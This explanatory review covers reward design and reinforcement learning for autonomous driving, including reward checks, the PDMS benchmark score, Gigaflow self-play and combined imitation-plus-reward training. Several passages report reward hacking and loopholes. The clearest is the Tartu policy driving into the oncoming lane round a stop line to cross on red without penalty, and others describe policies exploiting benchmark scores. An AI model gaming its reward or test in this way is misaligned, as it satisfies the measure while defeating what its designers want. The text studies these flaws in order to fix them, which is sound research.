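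Knox and colleagues compared these figures with rates of police-reported crashes in the United States. The LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving even for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. That implies roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager. They calculated the drunk teenager's risk by multiplying a sober teenager's by 37, so the sober teenager would drive about 75,000 km per crash.

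The comparison is rough. LeTS-Drive moves at about walking pace, and many bumps at that speed are never reported to police. One of the other rewards came from a racing video game, where road safety isn't a concern. The calculations also ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Still, none of this is likely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

A reward that tolerates a crash every kilometre won't necessarily produce a car that crashes that often, because the policy still earns more reward by avoiding crashes. The weights matter when driving more safely means giving up reward elsewhere. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, saving ten seconds is worth 10 points, so at average speed a policy should accept up to a 1 in 233 extra risk of collision, possibly with a pedestrian, to save that time.

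To hold the policy to the sober teenager's standard in the 10 km example, the designer would have to change the crash reward from −90 to about −75,000. Designers avoid such large penalties because a policy early in training crashes on most trips and would quickly learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

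### Loopholes, gaps and guesswork

The survey found no car driving in endless circles for points. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had seen the worst loopholes during development and adjusted the reward to remove them. The survey did find a subtle case in the racing game, whose reward falls as the car moves away from the middle of the track. The trained car stuck to the middle, although the fastest line through a bend usually cuts across it. To test a suspected loophole, the researchers recommend taking a recorded drive that shows the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

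All ten closely studied reward functions omitted at least one of the eight attributes on the researchers' list: progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this kind of omission. Deciding whether a reward function omits an attribute involves some guesswork. For example, LeTS-Drive's penalties for time and acceleration might count as a rough measure of fuel use and even comfort, though they don't capture passengers' alarm at late braking.

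Overlapping terms make a reward function count the same harm twice. A function that penalises both collisions and repair bills, for example, penalises a dented bumper twice. Both terms are still needed, because only the collision penalty covers injuries to people and only the repair term covers worn brakes, so the designer has to remove repair costs from the collision penalty.

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used for tuning, and it gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons with others. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for reward-shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, and in cases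 where watching a policy teaches designers something about what they want.

The eighth check is for omitted details that affect what a policy learns. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. Most of the ten used γ = 0.99, which gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps. In the racing game, where each step lasts 33 milliseconds, that is 3.3 seconds. Another paper used the same γ with two-second steps, which gives a horizon of more than three minutes.

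### A score that can drop to zero

Newer work often takes its reward from a benchmark instead. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a popular one based on recordings of real driving. The policy sees the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulation then moves the car along that plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and produces the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). Some developers now use this score directly as a training reward, as Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) do in *FocusDrive*.

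PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The two factors in front act as gates:

- NC (no at-fault collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.

The rest is a weighted average:

- EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with that of a rule-based planner.
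- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to hitting something at its current speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and similar measures stay within fixed limits, and otherwise 0.

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk and safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
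| Brisk, too close to the car in front | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Standing still | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Brisk, hits a cyclist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

This reward passes the second of Knox and colleagues' checks, since standing still beats crashing, but does much worse on the third. A benchmark result is an average over many scenes, and a policy in training maximises an expected score, so gains in other scenes can offset a zero in one. The cautious plan in the table always scores 0.92. A brisk plan that scores 1 when it works and 0 when it hits somebody has the same average if it hits somebody 8 per cent of the time. It could hit somebody in 42 per cent of these four-second scenes and still match the average for standing still. Like a penalty in a weighted sum, the gates therefore let a policy trade collisions for higher scores in other scenes.

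Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. They lose points almost entirely on progress, where they average 87.5 because the rule-based planner gets further in four seconds. A policy can therefore beat the human score by driving faster than people do.

PDMS also misses some driving faults. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of plans that matched in speed and passed the same safety checks, but one plan in each pair went the wrong way along a lane. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, yet their average score differed from that of the right-way plans by 0.00002. Plans failed the comfort term in only 0.14 per cent of the evaluations, so it rarely separates a smooth ride from a jerky one.

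*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version of NAVSIM with an extended score. According to *DriveWLA* (2026), the new formula adds two gates, one for driving in the right direction and one for obeying traffic lights. It also adds a lane-keeping term and replaces the single comfort term with two, one for continuing the car's earlier motion smoothly and one for consistency between successive plans.

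If the recorded human driver scored zero on a term, the evaluator gives the policy full marks for it, except on one comfort term. This makes sense when the human had to cross a line to pass a parked lorry, but it also excuses the policy when the human made a mistake.

Results on the extended score show the tension between safety and progress. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a policy whose reward included only the safety terms scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but made little progress, and its overall score was 72.0. Adding progress to the reward raised the overall score to 82.4, though some increase was inevitable because the overall score counts progress.

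### One red light, several verdicts

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that driving benchmarks don't all penalise the same things. This suggests that researchers disagree about what good driving is. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, the score ignores red lights but penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so a car approaching a light that has just changed can score higher by driving through than by stopping.

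NAVSIM's first score is an efficient version of nuPlan's, and the *NAVSIM* paper acknowledges that both ignore stop signs and traffic lights. The extended score drops to zero for the whole scene if the car runs a red light, unless the human driver ran it too.

A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of lawful driving unless the benchmark checks the law in question. Still, one policy can do well on several benchmarks despite the contradictions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, and it beat specialist systems on CARLA, nuPlan and a third benchmark.

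### Putting a price on it

Much of the trouble with weighted sums is that nobody can justify the weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a delay of up to 35 minutes is worth accepting to avoid that risk. But there is no official price for fear or for blocking somebody's driveway. The designers would also have to decide whether a dollar lost by a pedestrian counts the same as a dollar gained by the passenger.

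### Learning the reward from people

People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to score either one, and a reward model can learn from these comparisons. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two main families of rewards, those that are learned and those that engineers write as rules.

Learned rewards have loopholes too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two loopholes in a score based on human raters' judgements of up to three trajectories per scene. The score compares the policy's plan with these trajectories only at three and five seconds, so the plan could stray from them in between. It also counts only the best match, so a policy could learn to copy whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest. For training, the researchers checked the plan at every second from one to five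 and replaced the best match with a weighted average over all the rated trajectories.

A reward model can also be less accurate than the rules it imitates. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to predict PDMS, among other things. A policy trained on the model's predictions succeeded in 20.8 per cent of tests, compared with 25.0 per cent for one trained on PDMS itself. The predictions are still useful for data that lacks the information needed to calculate PDMS.

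Knox and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Designers learn a reward because nobody can write down the true one, so they can't compare the two to find out whether the learned reward is right. Most of the checks Knox and colleagues propose would still work, because they test the finished reward regardless of how it was made. For example, a company could compare its reward model's scores for a crash and a parked car.

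### Ranking the rules

Another approach is to rank the rules by importance. The car compares two plans on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if the plans tie. If avoiding collisions with people ranks above comfort, a more comfortable ride can't make up for hitting someone.

When rules are unranked, a serious violation can score the same as a minor one. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives each traffic rule that applies a score of +1 if the car obeys it and −1 if it doesn't, and the main part of its reward is the average of these scores. Suppose three rules apply. A car that runs a red light but obeys the other two gets (−1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.33, and so does a car that stops at the light but breaks one trivial rule. Similarly, PDMS gives zero both to a plan that swerves onto the verge to avoid a child and to a plan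 that hits the child. A ranking with collisions at the top would separate the two plans in each case.

But a strict ranking handles probabilities poorly. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if even the smallest reduction in that risk outranks any amount of progress, the car should always stay parked. The third check depends on there being a chance of success high enough to make driving worthwhile, but under a strict ranking only certainty would be high enough. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but then they have to choose the threshold. A ranking also requires agreement on the order of lesser rules, such as whether giving a smooth ride matters more than not holding up the traffic behind.

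### Setting limits

Instead of charging for a serious offence, a designer can make it end the episode. Jaeger and colleagues built a reward for CARLA on this principle:

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T

Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 that applies to something the car may do in an emergency, such as exceeding the speed limit. A collision ends the drive, so the car can't earn any more points. T is an extra penalty at the end of the drive, set to 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else. Only 100 points are available on any route, so waiting at a green light earns nothing.

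This reward gives the learner little guidance, and at first it scored 21 on CARLA's driving score, compared with 34 for Roach's reward. With four times as much data in each update, the new reward's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because the policy trained with it got stuck collecting points for position and heading without driving properly. With 300 million training steps, the new reward's score reached 64. A rule-based planner that knew in advance which hazards were coming scored 73.

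The new reward fails Knox and colleagues' second check, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. A crash also loses fewer points the later it happens, since the car misses out on only the rest of the route and the extra point. With 1 per cent of the route to go, a crash loses 2 points out of 100. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep T small so that an untrained policy isn't penalised for starting to drive.

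Designers can instead state the limit directly and maximise progress subject to it, such as no more than one crash per 75,000 km. A common training method raises the collision penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is well within the limit, so designers don't have to guess the penalty's weight. They still have to choose the limit and measure whether the policy meets it. At that rate, a million kilometres of simulated driving would contain only about 13 crashes, too few to estimate the rate to much better than 30 per cent.

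## Learning to drive by self-play in simulation

Because crashes are dangerous, developers do most reinforcement learning for driving in simulation. In an early exception, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the British start-up Wayve taught a real car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road (*Learning to Drive in a Day*, 2018).

The car was a small electric two-seater with one camera on the roof and a safety driver ready to take over. At each step the network received the camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was the car's forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver intervened, so the rewards added up to the distance the car covered on its own. Nobody had to write a formula for good driving, because the reward relied on the safety driver's judgement.

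A policy that simply drove straight ahead needed an intervention every 23 metres. After 11 practice runs, which took 15 minutes and covered 196 metres in total, the best policy drove the whole road without an intervention. The conditions were gentle, since a run also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h, and the safety driver steered the car back to the middle of the lane before the next run. The learner explored by adding random variation to its actions, which the team had to keep mild enough for the driver to tolerate.

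The practice runs averaged 18 metres, so corrections came quickly. A policy that needed help once every 10,000 km would have to drive that far for each new correction. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that their reward becomes less informative as the driving improves, and that a policy could score better by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, which cross oncoming traffic.

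### A world made of rectangles

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built Gigaflow, a simulator that takes so little compute to run that even rare mistakes occur many times during practice. It doesn't simulate cameras or weather, and it represents each road user as a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed. Its eight maps have 136 km of lanes in total, and it stretches, skews and flips them into 128 variants. Gigaflow places up to 150 road users at random on a map and gives each a random destination, with up to three waypoints on the way.

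Eight graphics processors can run 38,400 of these simulated worlds at once. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000.

Gigaflow trains by self-play, meaning that one policy controls all the road users. Every 0.3 seconds, each one observes its own motion, the nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the size, position and speed of the 20 nearest road users. It then picks one of 12 combinations of changes to its forward and sideways acceleration. Each road user receives its own reward, and their combined experience trains the same network, so the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy.

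In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later, only those on the right got through. After about 90 million km of practice, cars from every lane merged reliably, though no one had shown the policy how to merge.

### Reward weights as an input

If every road user behaved alike, the policy would learn to drive only among drivers like itself. At the start of each episode, the simulator therefore gives each road user its own size, from roughly a pedestrian's to a lorry's, and its own reward weights. These are some of the main terms, where w is the weight:

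| What happens | Reward | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | fixed |
| Collision at v metres per second | −(w + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | −w | 0 to 0.1 |

A road user with w = 0 loses one point for a collision at 10 metres per second, the same amount it earns for reaching a waypoint. A road user with w = 3 loses four points for the same collision, so it should refuse some gaps that the one with w = 0 has reason to take.

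The policy receives its own weights as an input but not those of other drivers, so it has to learn a range of driving styles and how to cope with neighbours who may be reckless. To make the traffic even less predictable, the simulator makes up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

Designers can also change the weights after training to make the same policy drive differently, but they still have to decide which weights are right.

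### Keeping only the informative samples

Gigaflow uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-based method that limits how far each update moves the policy. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse things turned out than the critic predicted.

Most driving is uneventful, so most advantages are close to zero and would hardly change the policy. Gigaflow keeps a running average of the largest advantage in each batch and discards every sample whose advantage has a magnitude below 1 per cent of that average. If the average is 4, the cut-off is 0.04, so Gigaflow would discard a sample from a car cruising along an empty road, which might have an advantage of 0.01, but keep a near miss with an advantage of −1.5.

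The filter removes about 80 per cent of the samples and makes training 2.3 times as fast. In shorter test runs, the policy trained without it levelled off at a lower CARLA score and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its destinations in time.

### Impatience at red lights

Discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards, so a long wait at a red light can lower a car's return more than the penalty for running it. Gigaflow uses γ = 0.999, which gives a horizon of about five minutes. Suppose a car has 4 points of reward ahead of it and would lose 0.5 for running a red light. Waiting 10 seconds delays those rewards by 33 steps and reduces their value by 4 × (1 − 0.999³³) = 0.13, so the car gets a higher return by waiting. If the wait is a minute, the reduction is 4 × (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) = 0.73, which exceeds the penalty, so running the light gives the higher return.

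To prevent this, the designers limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, so that a policy with a high red-light penalty never gained by running a red light. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the trained policy also waited at the much longer lights in the benchmarks. The fix did not correct the flaw in the reward, so further training with realistic lights could bring the problem back.

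### Three benchmarks and 17.5 years

The researchers then tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. The CARLA figures are averages over three sets of routes. Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo's cars, has no overall score, so the researchers devised one from progress, collisions and departures from the road.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
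| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

They also reviewed the 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and blamed none on the policy. In nine, for example, sensor noise or a faulty starting position had put another road user in the same space as the car. Of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

In a separate test in Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For comparison, the researchers cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in narrower settings such as San Francisco.

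The test was much easier than a real road. Each world held 50 vehicles, all driven by the same policy with the highest collision penalty. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, had the policy make decisions more often and padded the perceived size of vehicles by 10 cm on each side. Every road user was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians or bicycles. The result shows that careful copies of one policy, with accurate data on one another's positions, almost never collide. This is valuable in a traffic simulator, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present it, but it doesn't estimate how often a car would crash among people.

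### Traffic that drives differently

The benchmark results are better evidence, since the other road users weren't copies of the policy. But *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner can nearly solve the standard nuPlan test by following its lane and checking for collisions. The surrounding cars are also predictable, because they all follow the same simple rules.

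The team therefore picked 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings and varied the traffic. They trained their own self-play policy with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. They compared it with a rule-based planner and with a hybrid that switches to the self-play policy when all of the planner's plans fail. Scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Replayed human traffic |
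|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| Hybrid | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained with. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the self-play policy lost 38 per cent of its score between the first and last columns, but the rule-based planner, which had no training opponents, also lost 29 per cent. Much of the drop must come from harder traffic, since replayed cars never react to other vehicles. The self-play policy also lacked Gigaflow's randomised weights, which are meant to prevent this kind of overfitting.

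In these busy scenes, the self-play policy still beat the rule-based planner in every kind of traffic. But in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes with replayed traffic, the rule-based planner did slightly better, 56.9 to 53.4.

### The Tartu policy and the red-light line

Researchers at the University of Tartu, in Estonia, want to put a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports on their first attempt, which followed Gigaflow's approach in PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, using a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Their main policy, a Transformer (the type of network behind chatbots), was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and was trained for the equivalent of 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

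On CARLA's test routes it scored 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. It completed 84 per cent of the distance, compared with Gigaflow's 97 per cent, and didn't crash much more often. The low score came mostly from traffic offences, for which CARLA multiplies the score by a factor below one. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the offences to find out why they happened.

They examined 110 red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training reward penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes. The researchers think this difference explains these violations. The policy had obeyed the rule it was trained on, so more training on the same reward wouldn't help. Its designers would have to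 train it on the rule they intend to enforce.

The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. In the simulator, the stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and crossed the junction on red without incurring the red-line penalty. The penalty for driving against the traffic was too small to prevent this. At the weights used in the test, it was about 0.5 points for two seconds in the wrong direction, compared with 1 point for crossing a red line. Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through the junction on red.

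Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights in CARLA, even though, as far as the Tartu researchers can tell, it modelled lights and penalties in much the same way. They don't know why. Evidently, not every policy trained on a reward with a loophole will find or use the loophole.

The reward had no penalty for running stop signs, so the policy stopped at them only when something else required it. The Tartu map stores stop and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and the researchers treated them all as give-way signs, which are far more common there. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, there was no one to yield to. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created danger.

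Adding a penalty for not stopping would be fairly easy, but giving way is harder to reward because the team has not yet found a general way to detect automatically whether a car has yielded.

### Rules that self-play has no reason to discover

Sisask and colleagues also built scenes on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the policy had learned. It turned from the correct lane in all but one of 128 scenes. In another 63 scenes, a car on a side road and a car on the main road were on course to collide. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the give-way lines, the outcome changed in only one scene.

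To avoid a collision, only one of the two cars has to give way. Self-play rewards any rule for which car yields, as long as it works among copies of the policy, and this reward did not favour the highway code's rule. Human drivers on the main road expect the other car to wait, so the same policy could be much less safe among them.

It was also inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, drove across behind them in 71 per cent and cut in front of them in 15 per cent.

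The randomised weights had the intended effect. Late in training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, whereas only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include one.

### Manufacturing rarer scenes

Most of Gigaflow's hazards come from other road users, whereas *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds hazards deliberately. Its simulator, built at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, fills maps of real cities with randomly generated roadworks, crashed cars, parked lorries and jaywalking pedestrians. Some cars follow hand-written rules, so the policy can't rely on meeting only copies of itself. The simulator also hides the destination for 30 per cent of the vehicles the policy controls, which forces the policy to drive sensibly without one.

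TerraZero also enforces more traffic laws than the Tartu simulator. At a stop sign, for example, a car must stay below a certain speed for a set time. A car commits a red-light violation when its path crosses the stop line on red. This definition, like Tartu's, would not penalize a car that had crossed just before the light changed.

On nuPlan, TerraZero scored 94.2, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. Its lead was larger on InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. There it scored 70.9, while the best earlier planner scored 63.7. A rule-based planner that scored 92 on nuPlan scored only 42 on InterPlan. The self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained also scored 42 on InterPlan.

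The InterPlan result suggests that practising rare hazards helps. It is weaker evidence that the policy can handle hazards nobody thought to include in training, because TerraZero's training scenes contained the same kinds of hazard as the benchmark. Wu and colleagues also chose which reward weights to give the policy for each benchmark, though they didn't retrain it.

In these experiments, the variety of the scenes mattered more than the number of real maps. A policy trained on five synthetic towns drove almost as realistically in other places as one trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes, scoring 0.720 against 0.731 on a scale where higher is more realistic. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a policy trained only on American maps scored 0.747, and one whose training had included Singapore scored 0.748. The maps show the direction of each lane, so the policy only had to follow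 the lanes and did not rely on a habit of keeping right.

### From lists of objects to camera images

The policies from Gigaflow, Tartu and TerraZero receive a list of nearby objects and their positions, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Training on realistic images from the start would be very slow, because the computer would have to render billions of images and run each one through a large vision network.

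Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, get round this in three stages:

1. A small "teacher" policy learns by self-play from lists of objects, as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger "student" policy drives all the vehicles in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws a simple camera view with boxes for cars and strips for lanes. In each situation the student gets into, the teacher works out what it would do, and the student learns to copy that.
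3. The researchers pair real photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes. The student's vision network learns to produce the same internal signals from the photograph as from the drawing, while the part that plans the driving stays fixed.

In the second stage, the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. In a test with a small network, a student trained this way reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than one trained by reinforcement learning directly from the images.

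The team tested the students in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings realistically enough to resemble video. A student that plans a single path scored 33.2 out of 100, while the same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 20.7. The researchers also varied how the student trained in Gigapixel:

| Training in Gigapixel | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation, without driving itself | 18.6 |
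| Student drives one car and the teacher corrects it | 30.1 |
| Student drives every car and the teacher corrects it | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the student drive and correcting it. Self-play in the second stage added only 3.1 points, although the teacher had also learned by self-play.

A more elaborate student, which chooses among 64 possible paths, scored 38.5, against 35.7 for its imitation-trained counterpart. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the student did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained policy tended to drive fast and so outran these cars, while the student gave way and got stuck. When the student did collide, it was moving at 2.0 metres per second on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation-trained policy. If speed at impact matters more than progress, the student may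 be the better driver in these scenes.

In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in TerraZero for 2.4 billion km, which took four days on 16 graphics processors, and then froze it. Instead of rendered images, they used 1.83 million photographs to train a vision network, each paired with a list of the objects in the scene. The frozen policy had to choose the same actions whether it received the network's output or the list, and the same scenes had to be similar in both. This training took ten hours on eight processors.

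The resulting policy outscored published camera-based systems on HUGSIM overall. The comparison is slightly uneven because the policy picks one action at a time instead of planning a path, so the researchers had to redefine two parts of the score for it.

Both teams still needed photographs from recorded drives, matched to accurate records of what was in each scene, although neither used human driving as an example to copy.

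### Between the simulator and the road

The results for Gigaflow, TerraZero, Gigapixel and TerraTransfer all come from simulators or recorded scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that such policies must be transferred to real vehicles before anyone can make claims about how well they work there.

A policy can fail even when it is moved from one simulator to another. The early Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because its cars responded differently to steering and acceleration. The researchers solved this by varying each vehicle's response by up to 10 per cent during training, without giving the policy the values. In real cars, tyres and suspension also affect the response, and Wu and colleagues say that randomisation alone doesn't fully close the gap between simulation and reality.

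Perception is another obstacle. The Tartu policies rely on perfect knowledge of their surroundings, but in a city, walls hide some objects and detectors miss others. Gigapixel's boxes and strips can't represent debris, bad weather or unusual lighting. TerraZero also needs detailed maps, which many places lack.

Sisask and colleagues think their policy collides and leaves the road too often for real use. They expect larger models and longer training to help, but not with every fault. For behaviour such as giving way, which they can't yet express as a reward, they suggest combining self-play with recordings of human driving.

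## Combining human driving data with a reward

Human drivers know when to give way, how fast to take a bend and how much room to leave a cyclist. Much of this is hard to write into a reward, but recordings of their driving already contain it. Policies that only copy people fail in ways a reward can help to correct, so several developers train with both recordings and a reward.

### What copying misses

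In imitation learning, every training example starts from a position that a human driver was in, so the policy never trains on the drift that its own mistakes cause. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far to the right. A second later the car is 20 cm off its usual line, where the recordings contain fewer examples, so the policy's next prediction is worse and the car drifts further. Engineers call such mistakes compounding errors.

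Recordings also contain few emergencies. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), an imitation-trained planner called ReCogDrive succeeded in 29.4 per cent of tests on 280 simulated safety scenarios. Copying also treats all small errors alike, so a path 10 cm from the human driver's counts as an excellent copy even if it clips a parked car's mirror.

A policy can also learn the right action for the wrong reason. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed a planner's acceleration input while keeping the camera images fixed. They found that fine-tuning on human driving had taught the planner to slow down when this input showed that the driver was already braking. This predicts a recorded driver's actions well, but when the planner controls the car, there is no human driver who brakes first. The researchers corrected this by setting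 the input to zero in half of the training examples and adding noise to it in the rest.

Training with only a simple reward causes different problems. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Self-play can also produce conventions that human drivers don't share. The Tartu policy, for example, gives way on the main road. Policies also tend to rush, because discounting makes later rewards worth less.

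### Waymo's combined objective

Researchers at Waymo and Google combined the two sources in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022). Their policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ·E[log π(a|s)]

The first average is the expected return when the policy drives in simulation. The second is the average, over recorded situations, of the logarithm of the probability the policy gives the human's action. This logarithm is −0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 for a probability of 0.01. λ sets the weight of imitation. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones there is no human action to copy, so only the reward guides it.

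Because imitation supplied most of the driving style, the reward could be very simple. With d as the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e as the distance to the road edge (negative while the car is on the road), it was

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle loses 0.6, and a car 0.3 metres inside the road edge loses 0.7. A car at least a metre from both loses nothing, whether it is moving or not. The reward has no term for progress, comfort or traffic law.

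The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. To find the hard segments, the team used a classifier that predicted whether Waymo's planner would have a collision or near miss in a simulation of each one. The team trained all the policies in the table on the hardest tenth of the segments, which it found worked best. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

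| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitators and 40 per cent less often than the policy trained only on a reward. Over all scenes, the better imitator slightly outperformed the combined policy, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The set of all scenes came from a separate collection of drives, so its failure rates aren't directly comparable with the others. The combined policy also covered less distance than either imitator.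 In a further test, a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

Lu and colleagues then sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the better imitator by cause. The imitator clipped something in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined policy. The reward penalised both errors. The combined policy had 7 collisions after straying into another lane or merging badly, while the imitator had none, which is consistent with the reward not including traffic rules.

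In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, other vehicles hit its car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. The imitator had 6 such failures. The simulation replayed the other traffic from recordings, so those vehicles couldn't brake. The test itself may therefore have caused some of the combined policy's failures.

### Choosing among human-like paths

Nuro, another driverless-car company, kept the two sources separate. In its system, described in *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh et al., 2024), a model trained on human driving proposes several paths, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks one. The policy estimates the expected reward and risk of each path. It considers only paths whose risk is below a limit, and if there are none, it picks a path to reduce the risk.

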